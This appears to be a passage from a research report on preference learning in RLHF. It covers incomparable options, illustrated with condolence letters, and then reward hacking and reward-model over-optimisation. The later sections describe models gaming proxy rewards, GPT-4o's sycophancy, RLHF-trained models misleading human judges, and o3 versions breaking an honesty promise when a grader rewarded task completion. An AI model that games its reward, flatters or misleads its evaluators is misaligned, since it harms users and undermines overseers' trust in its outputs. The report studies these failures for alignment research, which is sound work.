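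Shirali and colleagues suggest averaging personal models when one policy has to serve everybody, which requires training and storing a model for each type of user. Serving each user separately avoids the averaging but, as Halpern and colleagues warn, can reinforce biases and create echo chambers. Personalising also assumes that the user is the person whose preferences matter, which may not hold for something like a condolence letter, where the sender chooses the draft but the widow reads it.

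When annotators disagree because they read the question differently, stating the context is the more direct remedy. Pitis and colleagues built over 20,000 examples in which the better response depends entirely on a stated context. In one, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and the better essay covers nutrition and history if it is for a nutrition class, or profits if it is for a business competition. Without the context, models could only guess. With a one-sentence criterion, GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 90% of the time, and a much smaller model trained on such examples did so 98% of the time.

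Pitis and colleagues also proved that the error in a predicted preference is at most the sum of the error from misjudging responses in a known context and the error from getting the context wrong. Better models reduce the first error, though some models tested in 2024 still failed to follow explicit instructions. When told to give poor answers higher ratings, one version of Llama 3 rated the better answer higher 87% of the time. The second error remains even for a perfect judge, because somebody has to specify whether "warm" means affectionate or attentive to the dead man's life.

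### Other voting rules

If fitting a reward amounts to holding an election, developers could choose the voting rule deliberately. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses importing rules from voting theory, including Condorcet methods, which elect any option that beats every rival head to head. Nash learning from human feedback, a similar method, looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, and mixes several responses if no single one meets that standard. Gölz and colleagues proved that it achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from one comparison per user, regardless of which pairs the annotators saw.

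Of the three condolence letters, Nash learning chooses the one with the prayer, whether or not the dataset includes the one with the joke. That removes the joke letter's arbitrary influence, but 40% of readers now get the letter they like least. Nash learning would also leave out the Pell Grant, because 80% of users prefer an answer without it.

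## Options that cannot be ranked

Voting rules and mixtures of rewards deal with annotators who each have a ranking but disagree with one another. A single annotator who knows all the facts may have no ranking of two letters, even though the letters are not equally good.

Suppose a hospital's agent writes two drafts of a letter to a widow whose husband was in pain for some hours before he died. The candid draft states this plainly. The consoling draft describes how a nurse sat with him through the night, and doesn't mention the pain. Everything in both drafts is true. An annotator reads them carefully and finds neither better than the other.

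### The small-improvement test

We can test whether the letters are equally good by slightly improving the candid one, adding the phone number of the nurse, who is willing to talk. The annotator prefers this version to the original candid letter. If the original candid letter and the consoling letter were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other. But the annotator still doesn't find the improved candid letter better than the consoling one. The two original letters are therefore incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

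In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) applies the test to apple pie and lemon sorbet. Whipped cream makes the pie tastier, yet a person may find the pie with cream no tastier than the sorbet. Every comparison must be in the same respect, so the test is invalid if the phone number makes the letter more useful but the annotator is comparing comfort.

Several other states of mind can look like incomparability from outside.

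| State | How the letters compare | What would settle the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | They are equally good | Any improvement to one letter |
| Ignorance | One may be better, but the annotator lacks a relevant fact | The missing fact, such as whether the widow wants to know |
| Limited discernment | One is better by too little to notice | A closer reading or a larger improvement |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which is better | A more exact meaning of "better" |
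| Incomparability | Neither is better, and they are not equal | A large improvement, or a change in the annotator's priorities |

Options can pass the small-improvement test just because the annotator can't detect small differences in quality. Suppose she notices only differences of more than 1 point, and the candid letter is worth 5, its improved version 6.1 and the consoling letter 5.5. She notices the improvement but sees no difference in quality between the consoling letter and either candid one. A larger improvement fixes this. If it is worth more than 2 points, twice her threshold, the improved letter must be noticeably better than the consoling one. If she still has no preference between them, limited discernment isn't the explanation.

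Vagueness is harder to rule out. The philosopher John Broome holds that in such cases it is indeterminate which option is better, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Chang objects that people could then reasonably settle the matter however they liked, but hard choices seem to require more thought. The dispute matters little to a developer, because on either view there is no definite ranking for a label to record.

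*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) takes a case from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Even if he had known exactly how much he would contribute and how miserable she would be, the choice would have remained hard, and a slightly larger contribution to the war would not have settled it. Wang calls such options "incommensurable" and contrasts the student's choice with choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday. Tossing a coin seems fine for choosing the holiday but not for making the student's decision.

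### A ranking that nobody holds

Incomparability leads to an argument against ordinary reward models:

1. Some options are incomparable.
2. A reward function that gives each option one number ranks every pair.
3. Annotators have to choose even when they can't rank the options.
4. The trained reward therefore contains rankings that no annotator holds.

Epistemicists reject the first premise. They hold that one option is always better, or the two are equal, but we sometimes can't tell which. Chang replies that people have authority over some comparisons, such as which dessert tastes better to them now, and can still find the options neither ranked nor equal. In other cases they can be certain enough for practical purposes that no ranking holds. The dessert example is persuasive, but it doesn't readily extend to Sartre's student, who could well be wrong about what matters more. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll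 and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also cite two empirical studies as evidence that people have incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked.

The conclusion mostly holds even if the epistemicists are right. If a hidden fact makes the candid letter better but annotators can't detect it, their labels won't reflect it. The developer would be right to want a complete ranking but would have no source for it.

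The second premise holds because single numbers always satisfy the completeness axiom. Giving the two letters equal scores doesn't help, because the smallest improvement to either would then put it ahead.

The third premise describes most preference datasets, although some forms allow ties. A forced choice looks the same whether the annotator has a firm preference, picks at random or makes up a preference on the spot. Wang adds the case of a traveller who can't rank Lisbon and Barcelona at first but comes to prefer Lisbon by deliberating.

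*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* examines how a machine would represent choices between options that cannot be ranked. An annotator might, for example, value candour and comfort separately, with no fixed rate for trading one against the other.

| Letter | Candour | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 8 | 3 |
| Candid with the phone number | 8 | 4 |
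| Consoling | 3 | 8 |

When she has to choose, she gives candour a weight between 0 and 1 and comfort the rest, but the split varies from one occasion to the next. Suppose the weight on candour averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. She then picks the original candid letter over the consoling one half the time. She picks the improved candid letter over the consoling one whenever the weight on candour exceeds 4/9, which happens on about 71% of occasions.

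A developer who fits the Bradley-Terry model to the 71% gets a score gap of 0.90 and treats the other 29% as mistakes, although the labeller made none. She always picks a letter that is at least as good as the other on both qualities and better on one. A single scale would predict that she prefers the improved candid letter to the original only 71% of the time, so repeated labels on all three pairs would reveal that the model fits poorly.

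The fitted score has some merit because it reflects her average weighting of the two qualities. It captures a real judgement if she would endorse equal weights on reflection, but if she would reject any exact weight, it captures only how she behaves when she has to answer.

The paper also considers assistance games in which an AI assistant can act, do nothing or defer to the person. Deferring to a rational person is always best for an uncertain assistant, but deferring is never best for an assistant that is certain what the person wants and considers her prone to error. Forced choices make a rational person look prone to error, so they can lead an overconfident assistant to bypass her. If she can say that options are incomparable, deferring to her is again never worse than the alternatives. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the assistant often can't rank its own actions when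 several values are at stake, so other actions may be equally defensible.

A defender of scalar rewards can reply that the hospital has to send some letter. That is true, but choosing an option doesn't require ranking it higher. Sartre's student could join the Free French without believing that it would have been worse to stay. Nor does the need to act explain why an agent should favour the same kind of letter every time. In RLHF, full optimisation multiplies the starting model's odds of writing one letter rather than another by

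$$e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.90 multiplies the odds in favour of the candid letter by about 8,100. Doctors who found the letters incomparable might send the candid letter to some widows and the consoling letter to others, but the trained agent would almost never write the consoling letter.

### Chang's fourth relation

Chang agrees that neither letter is better and that they aren't equal, but says they can still be compared. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that ethics, law and economics wrongly assume that better, worse and equal are the only possible relations, and she adds a fourth, parity.

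According to *Hard Choices*, a difference in value has a size and may also favour one side.

| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | Yes | More than zero |
| Equally good | No | Zero |
| On a par | No | More than zero |

The sorbet and the pie differ in tastiness, but neither is tastier than the other. They are still comparable, because a generous slice of pie is better than a thimbleful of sorbet. Similarly, a thoughtful, candid letter is better than a consoling note of one careless line.

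Chang uses "incomparable" in a narrower sense than this report, for options that stand in no relation at all. She argues that people could choose between such options only arbitrarily, without the guidance of reason. Yet people choose careers and places to live rationally, she says, and sometimes conclude that they have most reason to take one option. But Joseph Raz thinks that choosing between a pear and a banana can be rational even if they are incomparable, because wanting the pear is enough reason to choose it. Chang replies that either this desire was already part of the original comparison, in which case Raz counts it twice, or it changes what the choice is about.

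Parity fits a scalar reward no better than incomparability does, but it suggests a different way to resolve the choice. Chang says in *Selected Publications* that the hard part is putting ourselves behind an option, and that doing so gives us most reason to choose it. A doctor who commits herself to being candid with bereaved families gains a reason to send the candid letter. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that this kind of tie-breaking doesn't apply to robots. Wang reports that Chang wants a machine facing a hard choice to stop and wait for human input.

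### Recognising a hard choice

A machine can stop at hard choices only if it can recognise them. Wang argues that current agents can't recognise them because they are built to optimise, and examines the two standard ways of pursuing several objectives at once.

A weighted sum combines the objectives into one score, so it ranks every pair of options. The alternative is a Pareto front, which contains every option that can't be improved on one objective without losing on another. It leaves many easy choices open as well as hard ones. A letter that scores 10 for candour and 0 for comfort, because it recounts every hour of pain, lies on the front beside one that scores 9 on both, though almost anyone would prefer the second. Wang's own example of an easy choice left open is between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake.

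The front doesn't separate incomparable options from equal ones either. Someone who would always trade a point of candour for a point of comfort values the original candid letter and the consoling one equally, yet both lie on the front. Measuring how evenly a model spreads its probability between options has the same flaw, since an even spread can also result from equality or a lack of information.

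Wang's case is weaker for language models, which readily describe a choice as hard. Wang regards such descriptions as predictions of what people would say, and argues that choice behaviour alone can't establish incomparability. But the small-improvement test, which Wang also uses, relies largely on choice behaviour. If a model declined to choose between the candid and consoling letters, preferred an improved candid letter to the original, and still declined to choose between the improved letter and the consoling one, it would pass the same test as the annotator. Repeating the test with larger improvements would help rule out the possibility that the model just can't judge small differences in quality.

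Wang explores a remedy that draws on the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a conflicted person to a jury in which each juror has a permissible ranking. An agent could contain several reward models with different weights and prefer one option to another only when every model scores it higher. Here are the three letters scored with three weightings.

| Weight on candour | Candid | Candid with the phone number | Consoling |
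|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 5.0 |

All three models score the improved candid letter above the original, but they differ on whether either version scores above the consoling letter. The agent therefore passes the small-improvement test. When designers use several models because they don't know the right weights, more data should bring the models together. Wang assumes instead that no single set of weights is right, so some disagreement should remain.

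Wang hasn't tested the idea, and it depends on a number that someone has to choose. If the permissible weights on candour run only from 0.45 to 0.55, every model scores the improved candid letter higher than the consoling one, by 5.8 to 5.75 at the closest, so the phone number is enough to decide between them. A developer who couldn't justify an exact weight now has to justify the exact limits of a range, though an error there affects only pairs close to the boundary.

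An agent that recognises a hard choice can ask a person, pick at random, or try to resolve the choice by revising its own priorities. Wang doubts that any current system can revise its priorities as people do, and warns that agents able to change their objectives might drift away from ours. Asking a person isn't always practical, since a self-driving car can't hand over control at every hard choice, but a letter can usually wait while a doctor reads two drafts.

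### Exploitation through trades

A standard objection to incomplete preferences is that an agent who has them can be left worse off by a series of trades, each of which it finds acceptable. Suppose an agent holds the improved candid letter. Someone offers the consoling letter in exchange, and the agent accepts because it isn't worse. Then they offer the original candid letter, and the agent accepts for the same reason. The agent now has the candid letter without the phone number. Johan Gustafsson uses an argument of this kind to defend completeness as a requirement of rationality.

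Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond by citing work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen. The trap works only if the agent ignores its past choices. If it refuses any option worse than one it has already turned down, it will keep the consoling letter, because the original candid letter is worse than the draft it gave up. Petersen developed this idea into a rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from such exploitation.

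The answer works, but it requires the agent to remember which drafts it has held, because that determines whether it should accept the original candid letter. A Markov reward therefore can't express the rule unless the state records those drafts. The answer also shows only that incomplete preferences needn't lead to a certain loss, which is not in itself a reason to build agents that have them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a separate reason, which is that a system that fills in gaps in people's preferences may steer them towards particular careers or ways of organising society before they have formed a preference between them.

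### Norms suited to a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept scalar rewards for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or solving maths homework, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. For assistants with a wider range of tasks, they propose replacing preferences as the target with norms suited to the assistant's role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. They argue that RLHF already works partly in this way, because annotators usually judge whether a response meets a standard of helpfulness or harmlessness, not whether they would want it for themselves.

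On this view, when two options are incomparable, a good assistant helps the person make an informed choice and stays neutral about the result. It doesn't pretend to know which option is better. An assistant that drafts hospital letters might have norms against inventing facts, hiding an error in treatment, and giving distressing details to someone who has asked not to hear them.

Wang objects that the norms of a role can conflict just as values can. A hospital should be both honest with families and kind to them, but its role does not determine how much of one to give up for the other. An annotator who cannot say which letter they prefer may be just as unable to say which letter a good hospital would send.

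Norms can narrow incomparability, though the objection is right that they don't remove it. A rule against inventing facts excludes some letters, however comforting they are. Unlike a preference between two letters, norms can also provide a rule for when the remaining letters conflict, such as requiring the assistant to show the doctor both drafts.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend the proposal with "thick models of value", which represent the reasons behind a value and its links to other values. A preference ordering can record that someone ranks the candid letter higher, but not that they value honesty because it makes trust possible. Knowing such reasons might help a system tell when candour matters less, though Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

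### Adding an "I cannot rank these" label

A developer could let annotators answer "I cannot rank these". Wang doubts that this would work on a large scale, because people would have to distinguish incomparability from indifference and uncertainty, which takes conceptual training. A small group of trained experts could do it but wouldn't represent the public.

The small-improvement test partly avoids this problem, because annotators don't need to understand the concept. If someone declines to rank two letters, the developer can later improve one and ask them to compare the new version with both the other letter and the original. The developer can also ask whether any further fact about the widow would let them rank the original pair. The test takes at least three judgements per pair, so it suits a sample better than a whole dataset.

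The label would not fit into ordinary reward modelling. If the developer discards the unranked pairs, the reward model still scores both letters, using what it learned from other pairs. If the developer treats them as ties, the labels contradict one another, because both candid letters should score the same as the consoling one, yet the improved version should score higher than the original. With equal numbers of labels on the three pairs, the best-fitting scores are about −0.75 for the original candid letter, 0 for the consoling one and 0.75 for the improved one, so the reward model ranks all three letters even though the annotators ranked only the two candid ones.

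A model that gives each letter two scores can represent the label that two letters cannot be ranked, meaning that neither scores higher on both. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* tested this in a simulation where the chooser could keep several options. The method used 100 choices to recover the chooser's two hidden utility functions, apart from differences that don't affect any choice. Real letters vary in many more ways than the simulated options, and annotators may weigh more than two values.

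Reinforcement learning would still need a single number for each response, but a response could include both letters. For requests where annotators couldn't rank the letters, the developer could give 1 point for showing the doctor both and 0 for sending either alone. For requests where one letter was clearly better, sending it would earn the point. A scalar reward can therefore train an agent to defer on hard choices, even though it can't represent the letters as incomparable. The agent would have to learn from the labelled examples which new requests are hard. If annotators had used "I cannot rank these" to save effort, it would learn to hand easy decisions back to the doctor as well.

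## How optimisation exploits errors in the reward

An agent that hands easy decisions back to a doctor is doing exactly what the labels rewarded, even though the developer wanted something else. Training brings out faults of this kind because it favours whatever scores well, including outputs that score well by mistake. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers build the reward from labels.
2. The labels contain systematic errors.
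3. Training searches for the outputs that score highest.
4. The outputs that score highest are the ones on which the errors are largest.

If all four are true, a trained agent's letters will be worse than their scores suggest. They may even be worse than the letters it wrote before training.

### Substance and flattery

Suppose an agent writing condolence letters to widows can divide up to ten units of effort per letter between substance, $s$, and flattery, $f$. Substance means true memories of the husband and practical offers of help, while flattery means telling the widow how admirable she is. Readers want only substance, so a letter's value to them is $s$. Annotators are a little too fond of flattery and label each letter with a score of $s + 1.2f$.

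In ordinary letters, substance and flattery rise together, because a writer who takes more trouble adds more of both. If the two have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, the correlation between the score and substance is

$$\frac{1 + 1.2 \times 0.8}{\sqrt{1 + 1.2^2 + 2 \times 1.2 \times 0.8}} \approx 0.94$$

A developer who compared the scores with widows' opinions of ordinary letters would have good reason to trust them. Training then changes the letters.

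| Stage of training | Substance | Flattery | Score | Value to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 2 | 4.4 | 2 |
| All ten units in use | 5 | 5 | 11.0 | 5 |
| Further training | 2 | 8 | 11.6 | 2 |
| Highest possible score | 0 | 10 | 12.0 | 0 |

At first the agent learns to put in more effort, and readers benefit. Once it is using all ten units of effort, it can raise the score only by moving effort from substance to flattery. Each unit moved adds 0.2 to the score but reduces the benefit to the reader by 1 point. As the score rises from 11 to 12, readers lose everything they had gained and more.

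The result depends on the details of the error. If annotators scored letters as $s + 0.8f$, they would still be wrong to reward flattery, but the highest-scoring letter would be all substance. If extra flattery brought diminishing returns, so that the score was $s + 4\sqrt{f}$, the highest-scoring letter would have six units of substance and four of flattery. A systematic error does the most damage when the agent can keep raising its score by doing more of the same thing.

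### How well the premises hold

RLHF builds its reward from labels by definition. Verifiable rewards can correct some errors. For example, a program that checks the facts in a letter could penalise an invented memory, whatever annotators thought of it. But the labels still determine the reward for warmth.

Earlier sections gave examples of systematic errors, such as annotators taking length as a sign of care or failing to tell a genuine memory from an invented one, but an optimiser can also exploit random errors. Random errors cancel out in an unlimited dataset, but developers fit a reward model to a limited one, and those that remain become fixed errors in its scores. Optimisers exploited such errors in Wu's reward models, which were trained on partly reversed labels.

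Optimisation may not find every error in the reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens outputs that the policy produces, so a reward model that overrates letters in Latin does no harm if the agent never tries Latin. Most training also stops well short of the highest possible score. But developers can't count on an agent missing an error, because better optimisation can suddenly uncover new behaviour. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a simulated running robot that began turning cartwheels and outperformed earlier policies by so much that it broke the simulator.

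The last premise combines a weak claim with a strong one. The weak claim is that high-scoring letters tend to be overrated. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive it from a simple case where the score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, a letter with score $\hat{x}$ has an expected quality of

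$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

When quality and noise vary equally, a letter that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and noise accounts for the other 2 points. Such letters will disappoint developers, but developers should still choose them because expected quality rises with the score.

The strong claim, that quality eventually falls, requires errors of another kind. Gao and colleagues suggest that a reward model can fail on outputs unlike its training data. Suppose the labels covered letters of up to 300 words, and the longer of two letters was usually better. The model may then give its highest score to a letter of 3,000 words. Alternatively, length may have been associated with quality only because attentive writers had more to say, in which case adding words would not improve a letter even within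 the 300-word limit. Both failures are forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on the proxy reward it optimises but badly on the true reward. In a famous early case, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a hand-written reward gave an agent points for hitting targets along the course in a boat-racing game. The agent learned to circle endlessly through the same few targets instead of finishing the race.

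Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be a policy's expected returns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

So a proxy is safe in this sense only if no policy change that raises the proxy return lowers the true return.

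"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls two rewards unhackable if switching to a policy that scores higher on one never lowers the score on the other. It proves that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The proof relies on the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. We can picture each reward as an even slope over the same map, with policies as points on the map. Unless one slope is flat or both rise in the same direction, there is always a step from any point away from the edge that goes up one slope and down the other.

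One of the paper's examples is a cleaning robot. Its owner cares equally about the attic, bedroom and kitchen, but the proxy gives a point for each of the first two rooms and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, this omission is harmless, because no set of rooms with a higher proxy score has a lower true score. The omission matters if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic half of the time, and otherwise cleaning nothing, earns 0.5 on both rewards. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the first behaviour scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

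The theorem still holds when we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy. It doesn't hold for a finite set of policies, where any true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to that reward. But a language model's probabilities can vary continuously, so its policies don't form a finite set.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because a hackable proxy can still lead to the best outcome when fully optimised. Under the score $s + 0.8f$, a letter with four units each of substance and flattery beats one with five units of substance alone, by 7.2 to 5, although readers prefer the second. The proxy and the true reward are therefore a hackable pair, yet full optimisation produces the ideal letter. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".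 The definition counts every disagreement equally, including those training would never encounter. The theorem does rule out a proof of safety that rests on the proxy alone and ignores how far training will go and in which direction.

### Why a low error is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on labels kept out of training. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a low average error does not guarantee good behaviour after optimisation. For any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model's average error stays within that limit, yet the policy that maximises its reward performs badly.

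Suppose one letter in a million in the data praises the widow in every sentence, and the reward model overrates such letters by 10 points. If it scores every other letter correctly, its average error is 0.00001 points. A test set of 10,000 letters would probably contain none of these letters, but an unrestricted optimiser would produce only letters of this kind.

Fluri and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently low error does guarantee good behaviour if the data cover every possible output. The rarer the rarest outputs are, the lower the error must be. There are so many possible letters that no achievable error would be low enough to give a useful guarantee for text.

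Similar problems remain when training includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose all the other letters score 0 and the starting model writes the overrated kind once in a million letters. Full optimisation multiplies the odds of writing it by $e^{10/\beta}$. With a penalty weight $\beta$ of 1, overrated letters make up about 2% of the output. With a weight of 0.5, the odds in their favour are about 485 to 1, so the agent writes almost nothing else.

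### Over-optimisation curves

These theorems show what can go wrong, but not how soon it does in practice. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022 with GPT-3 models. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimised against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

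They measured the amount of optimisation by $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the distance that the KL penalty uses. The gain in gold score followed one curve when the system picked the best of $n$ responses, and another when it used reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data, and this $\beta$ is not the penalty weight. The first term represents the early gain, and the second represents the growing damage from errors in the proxy.

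With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at a gain of 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. With 60,000 responses, the gain falls to 1.16, though the proxy score is still rising. Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-$n$ formula to data from up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

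Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so quality fell more slowly. More labels also helped, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller policy's.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern of over-optimisation in methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted the share of responses that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting policy, but it did not cure over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Evidently, training can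 still exploit other biases after a known one is removed.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL distance, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The derivation assumes that each response's true quality is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The expected best of $m$ such draws grows as $\sqrt{2\log m}$, and $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses. The data therefore limit the gain to about $\sqrt{\log M}$, while a policy confined to a distance of $K$ can't gain more than about $\sqrt{K}$. This means a developer should increase the allowed distance in proportion to the logarithm of the dataset's size. A tighter limit leaves some of the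 information in the labels unused, and a looser one risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the square root is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns to data. By their formula, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by only about 40%.

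Both experiments compare a reward model with the source of its labels and treat that source as correct. If the labels come from annotators who overvalue flattery, the gold score itself is $s + 1.2f$. That score could keep rising, with no sign of over-optimisation, while the letters became useless to widows. Gao and colleagues list this mismatch between labels and human intent as the main limitation of their work. It may be the larger part of the problem for psychometric judgements, but their curves can't measure it.

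### When approval is the error

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the ratings, like the score for ordinary letters, were a good guide to quality until training optimised heavily for them.

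The checks before release did not stop the update. The new model did well in automated tests, and a small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the favourable numbers. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same approval that training had rewarded.

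This case fits the four premises well, but it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and said only what it believed the cause was. One could also object that users liked the agreeable model and OpenAI overruled them. The company answered that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may enjoy being told that a rash decision is brave and regret it a month later, but a thumbs-up records only the enjoyment.

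Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, because their tasks had correct answers. They trained models with RLHF to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge the outputs within three to ten minutes. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

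The trained models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for wrong answers. Some of their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that people tended to run. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. The judges had limited time, as annotators usually do, and would have caught more of the errors with unlimited time.

Wen and colleagues could detect the change only because they knew the right answers. If training made condolence letters more convincing to annotators but no more comforting, the labels would show an improvement, and a developer would have no right answers to check them against.

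### Reward as a pressure and reward as a goal

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued against descriptions like "the sycophantic model wanted approval" in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Training uses reward to strengthen whatever computation led to a high-scoring output. This shapes an agent's habits, much as breeding shapes a dog's, and the agent need not represent the reward or care about it. A letter-writing agent can learn to flatter without any concept of annotators.

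Turner's point is about what training has to produce, so some models may still come to think about their reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward-hacking from reward-seeking, either of which can occur without the other. Reward-hacking is unintended behaviour that scores well, while reward-seeking is reasoning about what would score well and acting on it.

| | Doesn't reason about reward | Reasons about reward |
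|---|---|---|
| **Unintended behaviour** | The racing boat circles for points | A model fakes passing unit tests because it expects a higher score |
| **Intended behaviour** | A model simply solves the coding task | A model could fake the tests, but expects a grader to notice |

The two models in the bottom row produce the same program, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which implied that the grader rewards one coding style while users prefer another. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the two copies use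 the style, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that sides with the grader has a positive gap. The method sets the grader against users because a model told only that graders like a style might assume that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it correctly identified that party.

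They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more often. In another test, a model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
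|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both conditions, the company's leadership and the grader had opposite preferences. The late version broke its promise about as often with no invented documents as with documents that favoured task completion. The documents therefore mainly made it honest when it believed that honesty would score well. This is disturbing because it may stop being honest when it no longer believes that.

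The method also detected the effects of training a model to cheat. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after such training.

Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the settings they tested, mostly coding, and note that the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The invented documents could also have favoured one party in some unnoticed way. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result by applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

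A simple model of selection suggests why results might differ. Let $p$ be the share of attempts in which a model reasons about its grader, and let $q_R$ and $q_L$ be its average rewards with and without such reasoning. In the simplest case, training changes $p$ at a rate proportional to

$$p\,(1-p)\,(q_R - q_L)$$

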